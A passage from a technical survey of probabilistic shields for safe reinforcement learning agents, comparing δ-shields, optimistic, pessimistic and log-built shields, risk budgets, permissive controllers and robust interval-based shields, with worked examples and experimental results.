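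The excess can become much larger. With ten optional risks in a row instead of two, $\delta = 0.5$ still allows all of them, because the probabilities are the same at every step. An agent that takes them all reaches a bad state with probability $1 - 0.9^{11}$, or about 0.69.

The reason is that $r(s,a)$ is the risk if the agent plays as safely as possible from then on, but the shielded agent may do the opposite at the next step. Jansen and colleagues point this out and mention a stricter rule, which computes the risk under the worst possible choices after the action and compares it with a fixed limit. In the three-step example with a limit of 0.2, this rule blocks the risky action in the first step, where the worst-case risk is 0.271, and allows it in the second, where that risk is 0.19, so the total risk stays below 0.2.

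But the stricter rule can leave the agent with no allowed action. If the limit is 0.15, the rule blocks even the safe action in the first step, because a risky action could follow it and bring the total to 0.19. Yet an agent that always takes the safe action has a risk of only 0.1. If a limit allows one risky action, a shield that lets the agent choose freely when to take it has to record whether the agent has already done so. Shields with a bound on total risk work this way.

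### Too strict where danger is avoidable

The δ-shield has the opposite problem in states where the agent can avoid all danger. There $r(s) = 0$, so the condition becomes $\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le 0$. For any $\delta$ above 0, only actions with zero risk pass, so the δ-shield acts as a classical shield in these states. It blocks even an action with a one-in-a-billion risk, and lowering $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.001 doesn't change that.

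The extra risk the shield allows grows with the minimum risk among the available actions. With $\delta = 0.5$, it blocks an action with a risk of 0.003 when the minimum is 0.001, but allows one with a risk of 0.8 when the minimum is 0.4.

Danger is often avoidable. In all four models that Heck and colleagues used for their experiments, some strategy has zero risk from the start. They tested each model with three agents and three safety thresholds, and the δ-shield gave the same results as the classical shield in all 36 cases. In one model, a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, an agent that ignored safety fell into the pit with probability 0.125. It therefore needed no shield at a threshold of 0.2, but the δ-shield still allowed only 2% of its choices.

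Heck and colleagues also tried a version that limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. This version can allow small risks where the minimum is zero. It sometimes worked well. In a drone delivery task with a threshold of 0.2, it kept the risk of an agent that chose its actions at random at 0.052 while allowing 84% of the choices, more than any other shield that met the threshold. But it still judges each action separately, and in the three-step example both risky actions add the same 0.09. In many of the experiments, it either blocked as much as the classical shield or allowed everything. In a model of a battery-powered device, it left the most reckless agent's risk at 0.479, even when the threshold was 0.01.

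## Building a shield that keeps total risk under a bound

The classical shield is safe and never changes a safe strategy, but only if the acceptable risk is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every safety threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP on which no shield has both properties. A designer who accepts some risk must therefore weaken one guarantee or require more of the agent.

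### Why no shield has both properties

In their example, a coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room offers a safe action, which ends the run without harm, and a fatal action, which leads to the bad state. The total risk may be at most 0.5, so the agent can take the fatal action in one room but not in both, which would raise the risk to 1.

If an agent takes the fatal action in both rooms, a safe shield must change its choice in at least one of them. Suppose it does so in the left room. A second agent takes the fatal action on the left and the safe action on the right. This agent is safe, so a fully permissive shield would not change its choices. But in the left room both agents have the same history and propose the same action, so the shield changes the second agent's choice too. If the shield intervenes in the right room instead, the same argument works with the rooms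 swapped.

The two agents act differently only in a room that the run never enters. A shield has access to a single run, but total risk also depends on what a strategy would do after outcomes that did not occur. With a threshold of 0 this makes no difference, because any chance of reaching a bad state, in either room, makes the strategy unsafe.

The same argument works for other thresholds if the first step has more outcomes. For a threshold of 0.2, the first step can lead to each room with probability 0.1, directly to the bad state with probability 0.1, and otherwise to safety. Choosing the fatal action in one room then gives a total risk of 0.2, and choosing it in two rooms gives 0.3.

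### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield's design has to include an assumption about how the agent acts in branches the shield cannot observe. For those branches, Heck and colleagues assume the safest possible behavior in their optimistic shield and the most dangerous possible behavior in their pessimistic shield.

As before, $r(s)$ is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$. Let $R(s)$ be the highest. The agent's choice $d$ in a state may be a random mix of actions, and $r(s,d)$ and $R(s,d)$ are the lowest and highest risks that remain possible after it. For a run through states $s_0, \dots, s_t$ with choices $d_0, \dots, d_t$, let $p_k$ be the probability that the run gets as far as $s_k$ in the way it did. Then

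$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\bigl(r(s_k,d_k)-r(s_k)\bigr),$$

$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\bigl(R(s_k)-R(s_k,d_k)\bigr).$$

The first sum measures how much riskier the agent has been than the safest strategy, and the second measures how much safer it has been than the most dangerous one. With threshold $\lambda$, the optimistic shield allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most $\lambda - r(s_0)$. The pessimistic shield allows it if the incurred safety is at least $R(s_0) - \lambda$. If its test fails, each shield restricts the agent to the safest actions. Each shield keeps only a running total, which takes little time to update.

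Take the three-step example from the previous section, in which the agent can take a risky action in each of the first two steps. The lowest total risk is 0.1 and the highest is 0.271. With a threshold of 0.2, the optimistic shield has a budget of 0.1 and the pessimistic shield requires a safety of 0.071. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in the first step to decide between the risky and the safe action:

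| Shield | Calculation | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | $0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.045$ | At most 0.1 | Allow |
| Pessimistic | $0.271 - (0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19) = 0.0405$ | At least 0.071 | Block |

The pessimistic shield makes the agent play safe instead, which brings the incurred safety to $0.271 - 0.19 = 0.081$. This is enough for the shield to allow the risky action in the second step, for a total risk of 0.19.

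The optimistic shield allows more actions, and here it allows too many. Suppose the agent always takes the risky action in the second step. If the coin flip gave the risky action in the first step, the run has probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ so far, and the incurred risk rises to $0.045 + 0.45 \times 0.09 = 0.0855$. If it gave the safe action, the incurred risk rises to $0.045 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.09$. Both are within the budget, so the shield allows the risky action either way. But the total risk is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.9^2$, or about 0.23. This exceeds the lowest risk by about 0.13, although the incurred risk on any single run is at most 0.09.

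No term in either sum is negative, so the incurred risk along one run cannot exceed the strategy's total excess over $r(s_0)$. A safe strategy therefore always stays within the budget, and the optimistic shield never interferes with it. The incurred safety along one run cannot exceed the amount by which the strategy's total risk lies below $R(s_0)$. If the incurred safety reaches $R(s_0) - \lambda$ on any run, the strategy must be safe, whatever it does elsewhere. Every agent behind a pessimistic shield is therefore safe.

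In the example with two rooms, the optimistic shield allows both fatal actions, and the agent is certain to reach the bad state. This shield guarantees only that the choices along any single run could belong to some safe strategy. The pessimistic shield allows neither action, although allowing one would be acceptable.

### Saturated shields

A safe shield could allow the fatal action in the left room and block it in the right, or the reverse. It could also divide the risk by allowing the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right, for a total risk of at most $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.5$. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, because allowing any further strategy would make them unsafe.

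An MDP has at least one saturated shield, and usually many, if some strategy meets the threshold. Each allows everything the pessimistic shield allows, and often much more, but they differ in what they add. The definition gives no reason to prefer one over another, and the existence proof doesn't show how to find one. For models with cycles, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without constructing them.

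### Building a shield from recorded choices

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step, using records of what an agent wants to do. The offline version starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of past runs. For each recorded choice, it does the following:

1. Tentatively allow the choice after the history in which it occurred, along with the earlier choices in that history.
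2. Compute the highest total risk of any strategy that the enlarged shield would allow.
3. Keep the addition if this risk is within the threshold, and otherwise discard it.

The second step is a Bellman computation on the tree of recorded histories. At each history, it uses the risk of the worst allowed choice. Where the recorded histories end, it uses the risk of choosing as safely as possible from then on.

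In the three-step example with a threshold of 0.2, suppose the first entry in the log is a risky action in the first step. Allowing it gives a highest risk of 0.19, so the procedure keeps it. The second entry, a safe action followed by a risky one, also has a risk of 0.19, and adding it leaves the shield's highest risk unchanged. The third entry, two risky actions in a row, would raise the highest risk to 0.271, so the procedure discards it. The finished shield lets the agent take one risky action, in whichever step it chooses.

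The order of the log affects which actions the shield can allow. In the example with two rooms, whichever fatal action comes first uses up the whole threshold. If the log begins with pointless risks, the shield may therefore be unable to allow useful ones later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries through another shield.

The online version needs no log. In the first episode, the shield allows only the safest actions. After each episode, the procedure tries to add the choices that the agent proposed and the shield blocked. Any it adds are allowed from the next episode on.

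Updating the shield during an episode breaks the guarantee, even though it lets an acceptable choice go through immediately. Suppose the coin toss sends the agent to the left room, where it proposes the fatal action. Adding this choice gives a total risk of 0.5, so the shield accepts it. If the coin had sent the agent to the right room, the shield would have accepted the fatal action there for the same reason. An agent that always proposes the fatal action is therefore never blocked and reaches the bad state with certainty. Each of the two shields is safe on its own, but the coin toss determines which one applies. Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield is fixed before the coin toss.

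A memoryless shield allows or blocks a choice based only on the current state. Anything learned from one run applies to every later visit to the same state. However, the shield can't allow a risk on one path and block it on another.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues included the new shields in the experiments from the previous section. The four models are a corridor with 15 states, a power management problem with 797, and two drone delivery tasks with 1,859 and about 87,000. Of the three agents, the greedy one ignores safety, the timid one prefers safe actions, and the third chooses at random. The researchers built each offline shield from a million steps of the agent's behaviour and limited episodes to 50 steps.

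The table gives the risk with each shield and the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The "difference rule" is the version of the δ-shield that uses differences instead of ratios. The classical shield kept the risk at 0 throughout.

| Model and agent | Threshold | Risk without shield | Classical | Difference rule | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% | 0.000, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.000, 2% |
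| Power, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% | 0.044, 84% |
| Power, random | 0.2 | 0.131 | 80% | 0.131, 100% | 0.006, 84% | 0.131, 100% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% | 0.054, 24% |
| Small drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0.000, 72% | 0.027, 81% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% | 0.000, 16% |

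The offline shield often let total risk come close to the threshold, and it allowed many more choices than the classical shield. The online shield usually allowed almost as many as the offline one. The largest gap between the two was in the small drone task with the greedy agent, where at a threshold of 0.2 the online shield allowed 54% of choices and the offline shield allowed 66%.

The pessimistic shield guarantees safety but allowed almost the same share of choices as the classical one. The optimistic shield blocked very little. With the random agent in the corridor, it left the risk at about 0.73 for all three thresholds, practically the same as without a shield.

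In the last row, the difference rule stayed within the threshold and allowed more than the offline shield while taking less risk. This can happen because the offline shield uses up its risk budget in the order of the log. At the same threshold, the difference rule also allowed more with the timid agent in the small drone task, whose risk was only 0.014 to begin with. But the difference rule doesn't guarantee that risk stays within the threshold, as the second and fourth rows show.

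The offline shield probably did so little for the random agent in the small drone task because it records choices by history. A random agent rarely repeats a long sequence of moves exactly, so a recorded choice seldom applies again. The memoryless shield doesn't have this problem, and it allowed 81% of the random agent's choices, but only 24% of the greedy agent's in the same task.

The constructed shields took more time and memory. Including the simulation, the online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. Part of the extra time goes to solving a small linear program, which checks whether a proposed choice is a random mix of choices the shield already allows after the same history. Any such mix is also safe to allow. Longer episodes also slow the shield. In the small drone task, the rate fell from 2,200 decisions per second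 with 10-step episodes to about 300 with 200-step episodes.

No shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. The amount depends on how many different histories the shield stores rather than on the size of the model. The online shield used 432 MB in the small drone task and 99 MB in the large one.

### Adding the remaining risk to the state

A different approach makes the agent decide in advance how to spend its risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend each state $s$ with a number $q$, the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still incur. The run starts with $q$ equal to the threshold. In each step, the agent chooses an action $a$ together with a new budget $q'(s')$ for every state $s'$ that could come next. The shield accepts the choice if

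$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s',$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest possible risk $r(s')$. The first condition prevents the agent from handing out more risk than it has, and the second prevents it from promising more safety than is achievable. If the agent chooses a random mix of actions, the first condition applies to the average over the mix.

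The probability of having reached a bad state never exceeds the original budget, however many steps have passed. A bad state has a lowest risk of 1, so the agent must always give it a budget of 1. Since no budget is negative, the average budget is at least the probability of having reached a bad state, and this average never rises from one step to the next.

In the three-step example, the agent starts with a risk budget of 0.2. If it takes the risky action first, the bad state uses up $0.1 \times 1$, which leaves at most $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.111, for the second step. A second risky action would need 0.19, so the agent can't choose it with certainty, but it can choose it with probability about 0.12, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2. If the agent takes the safe action first, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the risky action in the second step.

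In the two-room example, the agent must set budgets for both rooms before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. The impossibility theorem does not apply to this shield because it covers shields that observe only the run so far and the proposed choice, while this one also receives a commitment about branches the run may never enter. Every safe strategy can pass the shield by setting each budget to the strategy's actual risk from that point. But the method only works for an agent that can set budgets, so a finished agent that only outputs actions would need an added component to set them.

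The bound $\beta$ must be computed with a sound algorithm. If ordinary value iteration stops at 0.2 in a state where the true value is 0.3, the agent can assign that state a budget of 0.2, which no strategy can meet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore compute $\beta$ by interval iteration. They also require that one Bellman update does not raise $\beta$, so that the agent always has at least one acceptable choice.

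They prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best strategy in the extended model earns as much discounted reward as any safe strategy in the original one, including strategies with memory. If some strategy has a risk strictly below the threshold, the loss from an approximate $\beta$ goes to zero as the approximation improves. The drawback is a larger learning problem, because the budget is continuous and the agent has more to choose.

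They tested the method on six tasks with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05. The smallest had 81 states, and the largest, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 even after they left the coins out of the safety model. The shielded agent stayed within the threshold during and after training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the same agent without a shield, but the difference was much larger in two tasks where the direct route leads through lava and the safe agent has to find a detour. Two common methods that train an agent to respect a risk limit without a shield learned the limit but failed to earn good rewards on every task.

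*ProSh* (2025) extends the idea to agents without a known model. Its budget limits an expected discounted cost instead of the probability of ever reaching a bad state, and its conditions hold only approximately.

### Permissive controllers

Before researchers built shields for probabilistic safety, they studied the related problem of designing permissive controllers. A permissive controller lists one or more allowed actions for each state, chosen so that every strategy that keeps to the list meets a requirement, such as a limit on total risk.

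A shield that allows every action used by some safe strategy can still exceed the risk bound. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two decisions and two actions for each, so there are four deterministic strategies. Three are safe at a threshold of 0.3, and the fourth has a risk of 0.36. Each of the fourth strategy's two actions also occurs in a safe strategy, so a shield that allows all three safe strategies also allows the unsafe one. To prevent this, the shield has to forbid one of those two actions, which also rules out a safe strategy. The number of minimal unsafe combinations of actions can grow exponentially with the number of states.

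To find a safe list, Junges and colleagues give each action a variable $y_{s,a}$ that is true if the controller allows it, and each state a number $p_s$. They look for values that satisfy

$$p_{s_0} \le \lambda, \qquad p_s = 1 \text{ in bad states}, \qquad p_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,p_{s'} \ \text{ whenever } y_{s,a} \text{ is true},$$

with at least one allowed action in every state. These are the inequalities of the linear program for a maximum probability, except that each applies only if the controller allows the action. Any solution proves that even the most dangerous permitted strategy stays within the threshold.

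They used this for a robot that knows the risks in advance but learns the cost of each action only by trying it. The robot explores within one safe list and finds the lowest-cost strategy there. The program then rules out that strategy and computes another list, repeating until the robot's best cost meets the target or matches a lower bound. In a grid with 625 states, the first list already contained the lowest-cost safe strategy. In a harder model with 1,495 states, the best cost after seven lists was 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9. The lists were sometimes less useful than they looked, because the solver could allow every action in states the robot could no longer reach.

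In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) look for the most permissive list of allowed actions. The user assigns each action a penalty for forbidding it, and the program minimises either the sum of the penalties over all states or the expected sum along a run. Their method also handles limits on expected rewards and models with an opponent. One aim is to leave alternatives in case an action becomes unavailable while the system is running.

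Finding the best list is NP-hard. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone has to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The risk threshold is like the weight limit, because each risky action the controller allows may use up some of it. Dräger and colleagues solve the problem with mixed integer linear programming, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no decisions. The solver produces better and better lists, all of them safe, so the user can stop it early.

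Choosing the list of allowed actions at random on each visit can be more permissive than using a fixed list, but a best way to randomize may not exist. Suppose an agent can stay or move on, and must eventually move on. Forbidding "stay" with any positive probability on each visit is enough, but never forbidding it is not, so there is no smallest probability that works.

Heck and colleagues note that, for agents that don't randomise, a memoryless shield is essentially the same as a permissive controller. The two differ in how the allowed choices are selected. A permissive controller optimises a score over the whole model, while the selection in their shield depends on what a particular agent has tried to do.

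### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Total risk within the threshold | Safe strategies it may block | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic shield | Not guaranteed | None | Lowest risks |
| Pessimistic shield | Yes | Any that could still turn out unsafe | Lowest and highest risks |
| Offline or online shield | Yes | Any whose risky choices it has not yet added | Recorded or live runs |
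| Risk budgets | Yes | None, if $\beta$ is exact | An agent that sets budgets |
| Permissive controller | Yes | Any that use a forbidden action | A solver for an NP-hard problem |

The offline or online shield is usually the best choice for an existing agent that nobody can change. If the designer plans to train a new agent anyway, risk budgets lose the least performance. A permissive controller is the easiest to inspect because it is a fixed list of allowed actions for each state.

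Some recent shields still don't bound total risk. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do the same, and point out that an agent may then reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

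Even a bound on total risk covers only one run from the initial state. If an agent's risk equals the threshold of 0.05 in each of 100 independent episodes, its probability of reaching a bad state at least once is about 0.994. If the limit of 0.05 is meant to cover all 100 episodes of a training period, the designer has to divide it among them, which gives a threshold of about 0.0005 for each.

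## Training a reinforcement learning agent behind a shield

A shield changes what a learning agent experiences, so it affects the finished strategy as well as safety during training. With a shield that judges one action at a time, each training step has four parts:

1. The environment sends the agent an observation, and a translation function finds the matching state in the shield's model.
2. The agent picks an action, either from a mask that marks the allowed ones (pre-shield) or freely, in which case the shield may replace it (post-shield).
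3. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward.
4. The learning algorithm uses the reward to update the agent.

### Which action the agent learns from

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that the agent can earn by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves this estimate part of the way towards

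$$\gamma\,\bigl(r + \max_b Q(s',b)\bigr).$$

With a mask, the maximum should cover only the allowed actions. Otherwise, an action the agent can never take might keep a high initial estimate and make $s'$ look better than it is.

A post-shield may replace the agent's proposed action with another. The executed action earned the reward, so it gets the ordinary update. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options for the proposed action: giving it the same reward or penalising it.

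Take the commuter again, with a reward of 1 for getting to work and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that driving is worth 0.81 and always waiting about 0.74. If a shield blocks driving, the agent's estimate for driving depends on the method:

| Method | Estimate for driving | Choice if the shield is switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Stays at its initial value | Depends on the initial value |
| Replace, same reward | 0.74 | Either, because of the tie |
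| Replace, penalty of −1 | −1 | Wait |

The penalty gives the best result here, but in a larger problem the agent may never have proposed the forbidden action in some states, and so never received the penalty there. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training with either method.

Penalties can also make learning worse. In one grid world, the agent could rank three actions, which allowed up to four updates per step. Only the agent that ranked actions and received no penalties found the best path, and the others settled for a worse one. In a smaller grid, the shielded agent reached the maximum reward despite penalties, while an unshielded agent with large penalties did not.

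Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a neural network, assume that the agent's own strategy picked each action. Pranger and Könighofer warn that replacing actions may therefore bias what the agent learns, but using a mask avoids this problem.

### When the agent still finds the best allowed strategy

To show that a shielded agent can still converge, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment and the shield as a single MDP. A pre-shield removes the forbidden actions from this MDP, while a post-shield gives each forbidden action the same effect as its replacement. An algorithm that finds an optimal strategy in any ordinary MDP will therefore find one in this one too, under two conditions.

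The agent must be able to observe any memory that the shield uses. In the water tank example, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield overrides an attempt to close it too early. If the agent sees only the water level, the same action sometimes closes the valve and sometimes doesn't, and the agent can't predict which.

Second, the rule for replacing actions must not change over time. The shield may choose a replacement at random, but the probabilities have to stay fixed.

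The agent learns the best strategy that the shield allows, which can earn less reward than the best safe strategy if the shield is too strict. This guarantee holds for Q-learning with a table of estimates, provided that the agent keeps trying every allowed action. Most methods based on neural networks have no such guarantee even without a shield.

A shield can speed up learning by removing bad options that the agent would otherwise have to rule out by trial and error. In the water tank task, all agents learned an optimal strategy, but those with a shield needed significantly less time.

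### Agents that depend on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this on a version of the game Snake with an opponent. One agent's rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake, a risky way to win. During training, every shielded version of this agent earned more reward than the unshielded version. After 270,000 episodes of training, the researchers ran each strategy for 1,000 games without a shield, and the version that had trained unshielded did best.

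This was true even when the shielded agents received a penalty of −100 for each blocked action. A likely reason is that the unshielded agent had learned from its own collisions, which the shielded agents rarely experienced.

If the shield must be removed, it should be removed gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield only with some probability in each step and slowly lowering that probability. The agent then starts to experience the consequences of forbidden actions while it can still adapt. This gives up the safety guarantee during the transition, so the paper suggests it for cases where the shield is overly cautious and an occasional violation is acceptable.

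### Software for shielded training

Tempest, the shield tool built on Storm, first appeared in 2021. Researchers mainly used it from the command line and had to write their own code to bring its output into a Python training program. Pranger and Könighofer's new library, TempestPy, takes over this work. For the commuter, two statements create a shield that blocks every action with a risk above 0.06:

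```
factory = ShieldFactory(
    model="commuter.prism",
    property='Pmin=? [ F "stranded" ]',
)
shield = factory.build(ShieldConfig(threshold=0.06))
```

The factory computes the risks, 0.05 for waiting and 0.1 for driving, and stores them. The user then wraps the training environment in a `PreShieldWrapper` or a `PostShieldWrapper`. Both work with Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface for reinforcement learning. The user also supplies the translation function, which returns the value of every PRISM variable for a given observation.

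Users have to write the PRISM model themselves, except for grid worlds, where the companion library MiniGridSafe generates it automatically, including slippery tiles and moving opponents. TempestPy uses sound algorithms by default for both MDPs and turn-based games. It lists every state explicitly, so it works only for fairly small models.

Pranger and Könighofer tested the tools with PPO on two grids and averaged the results over five runs. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, where it slipped north or south with probability 0.1. Agents shielded with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. These thresholds limit the risk of each action separately, so they do not bound the total risk of a run.

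An opponent patrolled the second grid. The shield guarded against the opponent's worst possible moves and allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

### Shielding behaviours that last several steps

Some agents choose between multi-step behaviours called options, such as "drive to the next intersection". An option can be dangerous even if its first step is harmless, so a shield has to check the whole option.

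In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) start from rules that give the probability that a single step is safe. They define the safety of an option as the expected product of these probabilities over its steps. Computing it exactly would require the transition probabilities, so the agent instead learns an estimate from experience, much as Q-learning estimates rewards. After each step, the estimate moves towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option.

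The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent is equally likely to choose an option with safety 0.9 and one with safety 0.3, the shield changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. Because the shield does not block options outright, the agent still takes the dangerous option a quarter of the time until it learns to prefer the other.

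The researchers tested this in a simulated city in which the agent had to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians. On the larger map, a grid of 43 by 43 cells, the safe route required a long detour. On the smaller one, the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 whatever it chose, so it could not always stop in time. They averaged over 10 training runs and compared two versions of the shield with agents trained by other methods:

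| Map and comparison | Fewer violations, safety learned in advance | Fewer violations, safety learned during training |
|---|---|---|
| Large, same options without a shield | Almost none left | 87% |
| Small, options with penalties for violations | 99% | 79% |
| Small, shield on single steps | 98% | 75% |

The one-step rules always count stopping as safe, even though an agent that tries to stop on the small map may keep moving. This helps explain why the one-step shield did worse. On the large map, agents that chose single steps never learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded agent with options did, so the improvement came from the options.

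The method does not guarantee safety, because the safety estimates can be wrong. Learning the estimates in advance also requires runs that may be unsafe. The experiments used correct rules, noise-free sensors and hand-designed options.

### Estimating unknown probabilities

Suppose nobody knows the transition probabilities, but a robot has taken a shortcut 100 times and fallen 3 times. The observed frequency is 0.03, but the true probability of a fall could be higher or lower. Here are four ways to turn the count into an estimate:

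| Method | Result for 3 falls in 100 trials | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson interval | 0.006 to 0.085 | 95% |
| Hoeffding interval | 0 to 0.166 | 95% |
| Linearly updating interval | 0.027 to 0.118 | No guarantee |
| Smoothed estimate | 0.102 | No guarantee |

The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the probability at which 3 or fewer falls would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the probability at which 3 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The Hoeffding interval extends by

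$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

on each side of the observed frequency, where $N$ is the number of trials and $1-\delta$ the confidence. With $\delta = 0.05$, this is $\sqrt{\ln 40/200}$, or about 0.136. The formula is simple, but the interval is often much wider than necessary.

The linearly updating interval starts with a range, here 0 to 1, that has the weight of 10 earlier trials. The updated range is $3/110$ to $13/110$. The smoothed estimate adds 9 imaginary observations of each outcome, which gives $12/118$.

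A shield that blocks actions with a risk above 0.05 allows the shortcut if it uses the observed frequency. A robust shield uses the upper end of the interval instead. For the Clopper–Pearson interval, the upper end is 0.085, so the robust shield blocks the shortcut. After 30 falls in 1,000 trials, the upper end drops to about 0.043, and the robust shield allows the shortcut. In a larger model, the model checker computes the worst-case risks from an interval MDP.

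### What "safe with probability 1 − δ" means

The intervals are estimated from random data, so they can miss the true probabilities. In the guarantees here, $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance that at least one interval in the model misses its true probability. If every interval contains its true probability, the shield's worst-case risks are at least as high as the real ones.

The safety threshold is separate from $\delta$, which bounds the chance that the data produce a shield that fails to meet the threshold. Suppose the shield is meant to keep the total risk of a run to at most 0.05, and $\delta = 0.1$. There is at least a 90% chance that the data produce a shield that does so. Otherwise, there is no guarantee, and the risk could be as high as 1. The chance that the first run reaches a bad state is therefore at most $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.145$.

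In the δ-shield, $\delta$ controls strictness, not confidence. Pranger and Könighofer write $\delta_\varphi$ for the largest risk that an action is allowed to have.

The usual method for covering a whole model divides the allowed error probability $\delta$ among all its transitions. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 transitions, each interval may have only a 0.0001 chance of missing the true transition probability. It then takes about 500 observations of an action to narrow its Hoeffding intervals to 0.1 on each side. After three observations, they still span the whole range from 0 to 1.

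### Sampling the environment before training

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the intervals from a simulator and then train the agent behind a shield with a risk budget. The shield is the one from the previous section, except that the budgets must be enough for the worst probabilities within the intervals. They prove that, if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every strategy the shield permits stays within the threshold. Under further conditions, the best permitted strategy also approaches the best safe one as the intervals narrow.

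The method can also handle outcomes that nobody has observed yet, if the user knows a minimum probability for any possible outcome. In the robot example, the lower ends of the intervals for falling and not falling add up to about $0.006 + 0.915 = 0.921$, so any outcome missing from the data can have a probability of at most 0.079. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.1, the data already include all of them.

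The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The researchers sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times and set the overall confidence to 95%. They compared robust shields with a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact and with one that had the true probabilities.

Agents whose shield used observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently broke the safety threshold. Agents with robust shields met the threshold in every setting where the researchers could build those shields. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no strategy could meet the threshold. With slightly more, the agents were safe but earned little. As the number of samples grew, their rewards approached those of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Each measurement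 of safety used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measured rates.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from records of an existing strategy and cannot try anything new. Galesloot and colleagues build Hoeffding intervals from these records, compute a robust shield, and use it to restrict both the existing strategy and any changes to it. They assume that the possible transitions are known, but not their probabilities. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action the shield allows has a true risk within the threshold if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

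They added the shield to two existing methods. SPIBB keeps the old strategy wherever there are too few records to judge a change. DUIPI lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes. The four test problems were:

- randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, some of them traps
- Wet Chicken, in which a boat should stay close to a waterfall without going over it
- Frozen Lake, an eight-by-eight grid with holes
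- a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts and about 118,000 states

The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times with $\delta = 0.1$. Both methods earned more with the shield than without it when the datasets were small, but the results were similar when they were large. The shield helped most in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the average of the ten worst runs with the shield was better than the average of all 1,000 runs without it, at every dataset size.

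On Frozen Lake with little data, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agents reached the goal. The shielded agents avoided the holes, but the unshielded agents sometimes chose unsafe actions.

The theorem assumes that every state has an action within the threshold. With few records, the intervals are often too wide for this assumption to hold, and the shield then allows the actions that look least risky. Much of its benefit on small datasets must therefore come from knowing which transitions are possible. More data did not always help, because narrower intervals led the shield to allow more actions. In some problems, this lowered the reward of the shielded version of the old strategy.

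### Updating the shield during training

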